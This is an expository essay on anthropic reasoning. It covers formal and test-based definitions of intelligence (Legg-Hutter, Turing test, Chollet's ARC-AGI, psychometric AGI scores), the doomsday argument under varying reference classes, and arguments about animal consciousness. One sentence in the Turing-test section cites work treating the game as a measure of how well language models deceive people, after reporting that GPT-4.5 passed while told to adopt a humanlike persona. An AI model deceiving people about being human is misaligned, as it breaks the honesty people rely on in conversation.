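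This test measures prediction, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted to measure action. It is also biased towards English and Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. The bias matters little for comparing chatbots trained on English text. But an intelligent alien who had never seen our chemical symbols would find the sequence above very hard, so the test would be a poor way to decide who else in the universe is intelligent.

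### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to any agent that can receive observations and rewards and send actions. It has no term for life, consciousness or a body, so neither a mule's sterility nor a chatbot's lack of metabolism lowers its score.

The formula also leaves out how much time, energy or memory an agent uses. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside Pei Wang's, which defines intelligence as adapting with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, count the missing resource limits as a weakness. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Legg and Hutter reply that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would give even a gigantic table of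 precomputed answers a high score if it worked well in enough environments.

Legg and Hutter treat consciousness the same way. If it affects performance, the score reflects it, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. This is reasonable for engineers, but someone who thinks observers must be conscious needs to know whether the table of answers has any experiences, which its score doesn't show.

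The scale also has no natural point at which observers begin. Zero can't be that point, because every agent scores above zero. Leike and Hutter note that one computable environment gives the full reward forever, whatever the agent does. Even a rock, treated as an agent that always does nothing, therefore has a positive score. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the performance of a median human on most cognitive tasks, so their threshold comes from human performance rather than from the formula.

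We could weight observers by their scores instead of choosing a threshold. In the toy example, a thermostat would count 0.69 times as much as a person on the first machine and 1.1 times as much on the second. If there were 100 thermostats for every person, a weighted random draw would pick a person about 1 time in 70 on the first machine and 1 time in 111 on the second. Being human would be a surprising coincidence on either machine, which seems a good reason not to use these scores as weights.

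The formula also scores ways of behaving, not individuals. A million identical copies of a chatbot are one agent in the formula, with one score, so anyone making an anthropic argument would still need another rule for whether to count them as one observer or a million.

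## Intelligence defined by test tasks, from Turing to ARC-AGI

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, so researchers usually test whether a machine is intelligent by giving it a task that seems to require intelligence when people do it. They treat success as the definition of intelligence, or at least as good evidence of it.

### Turing's game and Block's machine

Alan Turing proposed the most famous of these tasks in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Some critics objected that a machine might play well without being conscious. Turing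 replied that we can judge whether other people are conscious only by their behaviour, too.

Language models have now done much better than Turing predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, only 21 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, did slightly better, at 23 per cent. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything else, so success in the game must depend heavily on style. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats the game as a useful measure of how well language models can deceive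 people.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place in the time allowed. Whenever the judge types something, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as the people who wrote the replies, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a thing produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

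Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge has 1,000 plausible things to type at each turn, an eight-turn conversation requires 1,000^8, or 10^24, stored replies. The machine still refutes the game as a theoretical definition of intelligence, because even an imaginary counterexample can do that. But chatbots can't be winning the game the same way. Even a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would have only one parameter for every trillion of those replies, so it must construct most of its answers from more general patterns. Block's objection is a more practical worry for narrower tests, where developers can prepare for most of the questions.

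### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's definition of intelligence is partly a response to that worry. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in enough knowledge or by supplying enough training data. A skilful program therefore isn't necessarily an intelligent one. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of three things:

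- **Priors** are what the system already knows about a task when it starts.
- **Experience** is the information it gains about the task while practising.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the behaviour that will pass the test differs from the behaviour that was good enough in practice.

He defines generalisation difficulty as

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that passes the test, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. H is Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter write as K, and H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to produce S when T is available. GD is 0 if T also passes the test, and close to 1 if T is almost no help in producing S.

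Chollet also expresses priors and experience as fractions of the solution. In simplified form, each task that a system learns then contributes

value of the task × GD / (priors + experience)

to its intelligence. Suppose a task has a value of 1 and its solution is 100 bits long, of which the practice program supplies 40, so that GD is 0.6. A system that starts with 20 bits of relevant knowledge and gains another 20 from practice scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A system that starts with 80 bits and gains 10 scores 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, although both can now do the task equally well. A machine like Block's, which has the whole solution built in, scores 0.6. The formula gives it the lowest score of the three but still doesn't call it unintelligent.

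Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be calculated exactly and depends on the choice of reference machine. It also depends on the value given to each task, which Chollet considers a subjective choice. He recommends giving no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one scale, and compares general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person will do well at many sports but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human reasoning is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

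Chollet adds that we wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities didn't overlap with ours. This standard is reasonable for testing machines that people want to use. It is much less useful for deciding who else in the universe is intelligent, because aliens could be brilliant at tasks we had given no value.

Chollet doesn't present his definition of intelligence as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

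### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The design is meant to control each term in the formula. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols such as arrows, and assume only "core knowledge", the expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think humans have from birth. The puzzles follow many different rules, and the organisers keep some secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

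This works well for comparing people, who start with much the same core knowledge. Language models start with patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, and often from practice puzzles. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. By that rule, a language model's score doesn't measure its intelligence in his sense, though keeping the puzzles secret limits how much a model can gain from having seen the answers.

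People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together they solved every puzzle. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it.

Machines did poorly on the puzzles for several years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that scores on the first version rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The best entry in the competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent in 2025, when the winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, and 91 per cent in 2026.

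### From under 1 per cent to 100

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, uses 135 small video games instead of grid puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal and the controls. The score compares the number of actions the player takes to complete each level with a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, set the baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player who completes every level in no more actions than the baseline scores 100 per cent. A typical person would score less, since about half of those who complete a level take more actions than the median.

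Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score at launch was 0.51 per cent. In replays from the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The game actually required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus failed the second level.

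Scores rose quickly in the summer, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. With the memory features that AI companies offer their customers, a model can also keep its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses older material when a game runs long. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

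| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

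Chollet told critics of the July results that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but that software made specially for the benchmark is not. That probably rules out Zeng and colleagues' system, which has models write each game's rules as a program and test them. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing the model.

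GPT-6 Astra's result surprised the organisers at ARC Prize, who had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

The number of actions corresponds to experience in Chollet's formula. It doesn't measure priors, so a model that had trained on many similar games would look like an efficient learner. The score also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which is more than $139 a game because the secret set it played is smaller than the full 135 games. Human participants received about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

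ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where the best score is still Fable 5.2's 81 per cent. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

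### Tests made for people

Another approach is to borrow the tests that psychologists use on people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities at least match those of a well-educated adult in range and level. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on different mental tests vary together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

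The latest scores that Hendrycks and colleagues give are 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. It got 0 for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. These figures are from 2025, so we can infer little from them about the models in the table above. But better results on ARC-AGI would raise the totals only slightly, because it tests one part of reasoning. Full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5's total only to 60 per cent.

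Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, because a model could score 90 per cent and still have a form of amnesia. If the score were the lowest of the ten marks instead of their sum, GPT-5 would get 0.

The comparison with a well-educated adult also means that this defines a high level of ability, not intelligence in general. Most people who have ever lived couldn't read, so they would lose most of the marks for reading and writing and many for mathematics and general knowledge. Counting only those who score near 100 per cent as intelligent observers would exclude nearly all of humanity.

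Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to a correlation between abilities (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. By this standard language models have more general intelligence than we do, but part of the correlation arises because newer models are better at everything. A correlation also describes a group, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular chatbot is intelligent.

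The same machine can meet one of these definitions and not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) considered the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under Chollet's or the psychometric one. The definitions measure different things, so better data on the models wouldn't make the results match.

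### Were the tasks only examples?

On one reading of this history, the tasks were only ever examples of what intelligent beings can do, and never defined intelligence. On another, they did capture what people meant by intelligence, and sceptics changed the requirements once machines had met them.

ARC-AGI's record mostly supports the view that the tasks were examples. Before any model had solved ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on it, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that "if ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". He added that as long as it was unsolved, you could be very confident that we don't have AGI. So the organisers never treated success as proof of AGI, although they did treat failure as strong evidence against it. Block's objection to the Turing test also predated GPT-4.5's pass by more than forty years.

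A task can be a sign of intelligence in people but not in machines because many different rules fit the human cases, just as many definitions of life fit the known cells. People who solve unfamiliar puzzles quickly are efficient learners, and none of them has read a large part of the internet first. Until recently, no test subject could show which of these facts mattered.

The complaint that sceptics have moved the goalposts is more convincing in other cases. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Astra meets the definition of AGI the research firm published 13 months earlier, and that the rest of the industry keeps extending the term. Keeping a definition fixed and checking it later is the right way to guard against such changes. But here it shows only that Astra meets Forrester's requirements, which Chollet never adopted. Anyone who agreed with Turing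 that the game should replace the question about thinking ought to accept GPT-4.5's result, at least for games of five minutes.

Sceptics also need to say what would change their minds. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its answer is therefore a reasonable one: AGI will have arrived when nobody can find a skill that people learn more easily than machines do. The first three versions of the test met this standard, because ordinary people could solve everything in them without training. ARC-AGI-4 may be different, since many people rarely have a genuinely new idea. If ordinary people fail it as well, the requirement will have risen above human level, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be fair.

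### Admitting a chatbot

If the tasks were only examples, neither a perfect score nor the scores below 1 per cent in March settle whether chatbots are intelligent observers. Anyone making an anthropic argument about intelligent observers then has to work it out twice, with chatbots in the reference class and without them. The two answers may be as far apart as the 98 and 50 per cent in the earlier example of ten beings like you.

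If the tasks did define intelligence, the date chatbots became intelligent would depend on the test. By Turing's game, it would be 2025. By a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, it would be November 2026 with the memory features on, but chatbots would not yet be intelligent in the standard set-up. An engineer could therefore change whether GPT-6.2 Astra counts as an intelligent observer by switching those features on or off.

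People don't stop being observers when they lose their memory, which counts against the possible reply that the observer is the whole system, including its memory. Bostrom's man with amnesia counted as an observer even though he couldn't tell which of two rooms he was in. Newborn babies would fail every test described here, and few people would deny that they are observers for that reason. So the tests work better as evidence for counting a machine as an observer than as a condition that every observer must meet.

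If observers also have to be conscious, the scores are less direct evidence that a system is an observer. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) relates Chollet's definition to theories of what consciousness does. If those theories are right, learning new skills quickly could be some evidence of consciousness. Success in Turing's game is weaker evidence. Chatbots learn to converse from human conversation, so their success is open to Schwitzgebel and Pober's objection about mimicry. ARC-AGI-3 is less open to it, since a model can't win an unfamiliar game just by sounding like a person.

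## The doomsday argument with different classes of observer

According to the doomsday argument, the number of people born so far implies that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Gott (1993) independently reached a version of it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The forecast depends on which beings count as observers, including future ones such as intelligent machines that might replace us.

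### From a birth rank to a forecast

If humanity goes on to colonise the galaxy, you would be one of the first humans, perhaps in the first 0.00001 per cent. If humanity is about to die out, your position is fairly ordinary, because a good share of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Leslie argued that we should prefer to think of our position as ordinary unless we have evidence to the contrary.

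Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion. Under SSA, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, so your rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. This raises a prior probability of 50 per cent for the smaller total to 99.9 per cent, and a prior of 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

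The exact rank doesn't affect the shift in odds, as long as both hypotheses allow that rank. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* uses a more recent estimate of 117 billion births so far, and with that rank the odds still shift by a factor of 1,000.

SIA cancels the shift, because the larger total starts with a 1,000-to-1 advantage for containing 1,000 times as many people. Simpson (2016) replies in *Apocalypse Now?* that SIA favours universes with more observers, which needn't mean more observers on each planet. The same number of observers could live in many small civilisations or a few huge ones, and more of them would have a rank like yours if the civilisations were small. But this assumes that there would be proportionally more civilisations if they were smaller. If the number of civilisations stays the same, making them larger doesn't change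 how many observers have your rank, and SIA still cancels the shift.

Gott's version predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at a random point in the Wall's life, so there was a 50 per cent chance that it came in the middle half. If it did, the Wall would last between a third of its age and three times its age again, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. For 95 per cent confidence, the limits are 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott estimated that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

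Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports testing the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with a success rate of 94.55 per cent. This shows that the rule works for a large group of things at different stages of their lives, but it is weaker support for applying the rule to a single case about which we have a lot of other information. In Bostrom's example, a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to predict its future from its age.

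Most people have lived in recent, crowded centuries, so it makes more sense to count births than years. If you are a random human among all who will ever be born, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent, in which case the total number of births is less than 20 times your birth rank. If your rank is 117 billion, the limit is 2.34 trillion births, which humanity would reach in about 17,100 years at 130 million births a year.

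Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists a "caveman objection" that early humans who reasoned this way would have been wrong. The first 5.85 billion people would have set the limit below the 117 billion births so far. But a rule that is right 95 per cent of the time must be wrong for some people, and this one is wrong for the earliest 5 per cent.

The rule of 20 also follows from Bayes' rule if the prior probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N, which treats every order of magnitude alike. SSA supplies a likelihood of 1/N, so for a birth rank r

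P(N | r) ∝ 1/N² for N ≥ r, and P(N > 20r) = 1/20.

Anyone with a different prior should get a different limit. *The Noonday argument* (Lacki 2023) shows why the rule needs this Bayesian justification. If your position in history is random, you are also unlikely to be very near the middle. So you could be 95 per cent confident that the number of people still to come is not between roughly 100 and 120 billion, but that leaves open a future with many trillions. Both intervals are statistically valid, but only the likelihood of 1/N is evidence against a long future.

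Lacki mainly objects that the same likelihood supports solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. If you give solipsism a probability of one in a billion, and the alternative is that you are one of 109 billion people, SSA raises that probability to about 99 per cent.

### Five classes

Nobody has counted the births in most other classes, so some of the figures in this table are only illustrative. For the genus *Homo*, the assumption is that half a million members of earlier human species were alive at any time over 2 million years, with one birth a year for every 25 of them. For mammals, it is 100 billion births a year for 200 million years. A third assumption is that 10 million people have heard of the doomsday argument and another million hear of it each year.

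| Class | Members so far | 95% limit on the total | Time to reach the limit | What ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 117 billion | 2.34 trillion | 17,100 years | Our species |
| Genus *Homo* | 157 billion | 3.14 trillion | 22,900 years | All human species, including any that descend from ours |
| All mammals | 2 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^20 | 3.8 billion years | Mammals |
| People who have heard the argument | 10 million | 200 million | 190 years | A habit of thought |
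| Humans and their successors | 117 billion | 2.34 trillion | 17,100 years, or far less | Every observer in our line of descent |

Adding the rest of the genus to the class of observers makes little difference. In Bostrom's example, the 40 billion extra births reduce the shift in the odds from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 833.

Adding all mammals moves the limit much further, so far that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable first. Scientific American notes that counting all organisms would also push the end into the distant future, but that is the end of all organisms, so it doesn't predict a long future for humans. The wider class makes our rank almost useless as evidence about how long humans will last. You are one of at least 2 × 10^19 mammals on either of Bostrom's hypotheses, and 200 trillion more humans would raise that number by only a thousandth of 1 per cent, so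 the odds between the two hypotheses hardly change.

The forecast for people who have heard the argument would come true without a catastrophe if everyone lost interest in the argument, and a convincing refutation might have the same effect.

Including our successors in the reference class changes which futures the argument makes less likely, though your rank stays the same because they don't exist yet. Consider three possible futures: 200 billion humans live and die out with no successors, 200 billion humans live and are replaced by 200 trillion intelligent machines, or 200 trillion humans live and there are no machines. If the class includes machines, your rank raises the odds of the first future against each of the others by a factor of about 1,000. If it includes only humans, the first two futures each gain by that factor against the third, but the odds between them don't change, so the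 argument gives no evidence about whether we will have successors if we die out after 200 billion humans.

Gott includes intelligent machines in the class of observers. He says that people who expect a new technology to guarantee us a billion-year future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" On this view, the limit of 2.34 trillion observers covers machines as well as humans, and machines might bring the total to that limit quickly. If each conversation with a chatbot counted as a new observer, and people began 3 billion of them a day, the total would reach the limit in about two years.

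Even without machines, the choice of what to count changes the result. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* suggests counting years of human experience instead of births, and puts the total so far at 1 to 2 trillion person-years. With 8 billion people alive, the 95 per cent limit is then about 2,400 to 4,800 years away, compared with 17,100 years if we count births. The limit is closer because most people in the past died young, so they make up a smaller share of experience than of births.

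### Leslie's way of choosing the class

Leslie thought we could choose the class to suit the question. Suppose you draw a numbered ball from an urn to estimate how many red balls it holds. "Red" is vague, but you can decide whether dark pink counts, as long as you apply the same standard to the ball you drew. With a different standard, you would be answering a slightly different question. Similarly, Leslie held that someone interested only in two-armed humans may leave out three-armed descendants, while someone else may include descendants with "godlike intelligence".

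Bostrom calls this unworkable because it would permit absurd classes. One such class is everyone born either on the day you were born or after 2002. About 360,000 people are born on a typical day, so at the end of 2002 this class had at most about 360,000 members. By Gott's rule, you should then have been 95 per cent confident that humanity would end within 19 days.

Leslie's answer, which he credited to Carter, was that the prior probability of humanity ending in any particular week is tiny. This avoids the absurd conclusion. If the alternative is another 1,000 years of births at today's rate, the argument raises a prior of one in a billion only to about one in 55,000.

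It doesn't deal with Bostrom's next example. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Watson and Crick discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance that this will happen by 2100. To put numbers on the example, say that 10 billion more people will be born if humanity ends by 2100, and 1,300 billion if it doesn't. If you count all humans, past and future, the totals are 127 billion and 1,417 billion, and the doomsday argument raises the probability of an end by 2100 from 25 to 79 per cent.

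We can instead count only people who know about Watson and Crick. If there have been 2 billion of them so far, and half of everyone born from now on will also know, the totals are 7 billion and 652 billion. The probability rises to 97 per cent. Both answers concern the same event and start from the same prior, so adjusting the prior can't reconcile them.

Bostrom adds that choosing the class to fit the question can seem to work when it doesn't. A person with haemophilia might use the argument to estimate how many haemophiliacs there will ever be, which sounds reasonable if haemophiliacs remain a constant share of humanity. But the argument would also give that person a special reason to expect gene therapy to eliminate the condition soon, and Bostrom doubts that they have such a reason.

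### A different class for each moment

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom proposes that different observer-moments may have different reference classes. He returns to the machine that tosses a coin and creates a black-bearded man either way, plus a white-bearded man if the coin lands heads. This time everyone spends an hour in the dark before the light comes on. If all the moments belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black should give tails a probability of 2/3, as before. But suppose there are separate classes for moments when a man doesn't know his beard's colour, moments when he knows it is black and moments when he knows it is white. Then everyone in the man's present class has a black beard whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

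One could object that the man had already accepted, while in the dark, that a black beard would favour tails. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it. In the dark he knew that he was currently ignorant of his beard colour, which is no longer true, so he need not keep his earlier conditional probability. People in the distant future will similarly know that humanity survived the dangers we worry about. If we put their moments in a different class from ours, our early birth rank gives us no reason to expect doom.

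If the man uses separate classes, he will accept trades that can lose him money but can't make him any, even though he knows the whole set-up in advance. In the dark, he would pay 66p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, with a refund if his beard turns out to be white. Once he saw a black beard, he would sell the same ticket for 51p. He would therefore lose 15p if his beard was black and break even if it was white. Bostrom claims only that separate classes are permissible, so a person who dislikes this result can keep a single class and accept the doomsday argument.

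The doomsday argument also does badly on Bostrom's test in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, which counts an argument as more rigorous the less it requires of the reference class. Bostrom explains that drivers often find themselves in the slow lane because drivers, taken together, spend more time there. That explanation does better on the test because it requires only that drivers in different lanes be much alike. The doomsday argument requires us to share a class with beings in the distant future, who may have engineered minds and quite different interests. Bostrom concludes that it can persuade only people who already accept such a wide class.

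### Compatible and conflicting forecasts

In a comment on *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument*, a user called Manfred writes that the class "determines for whom the bell tolls". On this view, different classes can give different forecasts without conflicting, because the forecasts are about different things.

Simpson defends this view with an analogy. Suppose you know how many people were born south of your birthplace but not how many were born north of it. If you are a Scot, you can use the number of Scots born to the south to estimate the number born to the north. You can do the same for Europeans or for humans, since you are also one of each. The three estimates differ because they are for different populations, and each is reasonable.

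The analogy fails when two classes must end together. Roughly 10 billion people have been born since 1945, when the first nuclear weapons exploded. Gott's rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the class of people born since then will have fewer than 200 billion members. Adding the 107 billion people born earlier gives 95 per cent confidence that humanity's total will be below 307 billion. But if we apply the same rule directly to *Homo sapiens*, the probability of a total below 307 billion is only 62 per cent.

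Simpson would reject the class of people born since 1945, because we can always find a recent landmark and make the end look close. We can't see the future landmarks that we have narrowly missed, so choosing past ones biases the forecast. This is good advice about where a class should begin, but it doesn't help us decide where the class should end, and so whether to include our successors.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue, as part of a method they call full indexical conditioning, that any sufficiently large class leads to the same substantive conclusions. The classes of humans and mammals do so if learning how long humans will last tells you nothing about what share of all mammals they will be. In the earlier calculation it did tell you something, because the number of other mammals stayed fixed while the number of humans grew, and the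 shift almost vanished.

Because its result depends on the choice of class, the argument can't supply a single probability of human extinction, but this dependence doesn't refute every version of it. Bostrom thinks the argument assumes least when it is used against a future with vast numbers of people in states very like ours, since we have the least reason to leave such people out of our class. That version could be right without any catastrophe, because humanity could last for millions of years with a much smaller population, or our descendants could become so different from us that they no longer belong in the class.

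## Arguing from being human to which animals and machines are conscious

The doomsday argument assumes a reference class and derives a forecast from it. Some authors reason in the other direction and use the fact that they are human to infer which animals and machines belong in the class of conscious observers.

### Body mass in place of species

Standish doesn't simply compare the number of ants with the number of humans. Ants are a family of species, and comparing a family with a single species makes the result depend on how people classify animals. Such a comparison also raises the puzzle of the Australian who concludes from not being Chinese that Chinese people are unconscious.

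Standish answers the puzzle by asking how populous you should expect your country to be. Large countries have more people but are rarer, since the number of countries with population x is roughly proportional to 1/x. Standish takes the two effects to cancel. He concludes that living in a country of Australia's size is no more surprising than living in a much larger one.

This isn't quite right. Under a 1/x law, as many people live in countries of 10 to 20 million as in countries of 1,000 to 1,010 million, but there is far more room above Australia than below it. If the largest country has 50 times Australia's population, only about 2 per cent of people live in countries no larger than Australia. (Real populations are spread more evenly. Standish counts 2.4 billion people in India and China, and 2.1 billion in countries of 10 to 100 million.)

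A simpler answer is that excluding Chinese people from the class barely changes anyone else's chance of being who they are. Chinese people are about a fifth of humanity, so if they were unconscious, that chance would rise by a factor of only 1.25. Excluding ants raises a human's chance by a factor of about 2.5 million.

About one person in 250 is Australian, so an Australian's nationality favours the hypothesis that only Australians are conscious over the hypothesis that all people are, by about 250 to 1. We still reject the first hypothesis because its prior probability is tiny. Any conclusion about whether ants are conscious must likewise depend on how probable that seemed beforehand.

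To avoid relying on species, Standish asks how heavy a random conscious animal should be. He combines two findings from ecology. Damuth's law says that a species of body mass m has a population density proportional to m^(−3/4). A study of insects found that the number of species at a given mass, S(m), is proportional to the square root of the number of individuals, P(m). Multiplying the number of species by the number of animals in each gives

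P(m) ∝ S(m) × m^(−3/4) ∝ P(m)^(1/2) × m^(−3/4), and so P(m) ∝ m^(−3/2).

If the lightest conscious animal has mass m₀, the share of conscious animals heavier than m is (m/m₀)^(−1/2). Half of them weigh less than 4m₀, so you should expect to be near the bottom of the range. Standish supposes that every animal is conscious, down to a nematode worm with 302 neurons and a mass of about a millionth of a gram. Your chance of weighing more than 10 kg would then be about 10^(−5).

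Standish admits that S(m) is uncertain and that the study covered only insects. The formula also seems to overestimate the share of large animals. Among animals at least as heavy as ants, it implies that about 1 in 10,000 weigh more than 10 kg. But there are 2.5 million ants for every human, so even if there were four other large animals per human, the share would be only about 2 in a million. Correcting the overestimate would strengthen Standish's case.

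### Gott's rule in the last step

Let A be the hypothesis that all animals above some size are conscious, and B the observation that you weigh more than 10 kg. The probability of 10^(−5) is P(B|A), the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. To find P(A|B), the probability that the hypothesis is true given the observation, Bayes' rule also requires the prior, P(A), and the overall probability of the observation, P(B).

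Standish sets the prior to 1, on the grounds that any lower value would only help his argument. P(B) is harder, because it depends on the unknown masses of conscious beings, so he estimates it with Gott's rule. If you are a random conscious being, you can be 95 per cent confident that you are not among the heaviest 5 per cent. In that case, more than 5 per cent of conscious beings weigh over 10 kg. Standish generalises this to any confidence c, and chooses c so that his doubt about P(B) equals the resulting probability of A:

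c = 1 − √P(B | A).

The table compares his results with those from applying Bayes' rule directly. The direct calculation requires a rival hypothesis, here that only animals over 10 kg are conscious, and gives the two hypotheses equal prior probability.

| Hypothesis | Chance of weighing over 10 kg | Standish's confidence that it is false | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals down to nematodes are conscious | 0.001% | 99.7% | 99.999% |
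| All animals down to ants are conscious | 0.01% | 99% | 99.99% |
| All mammals are conscious | 1.4% | About 90% | 98.6% |

Standish's last step assumes its conclusion. If every animal down to nematodes is conscious, only 1 conscious being in 100,000 weighs more than 10 kg. So anyone who is 99.7 per cent confident that more than 0.3 per cent of conscious beings weigh over 10 kg is already 99.7 per cent confident that the hypothesis is false. Setting the hypothesis's prior probability to 1 doesn't help either, because the probability of your weight must then equal its probability given the hypothesis, and the hypothesis remains certain whatever you weigh.

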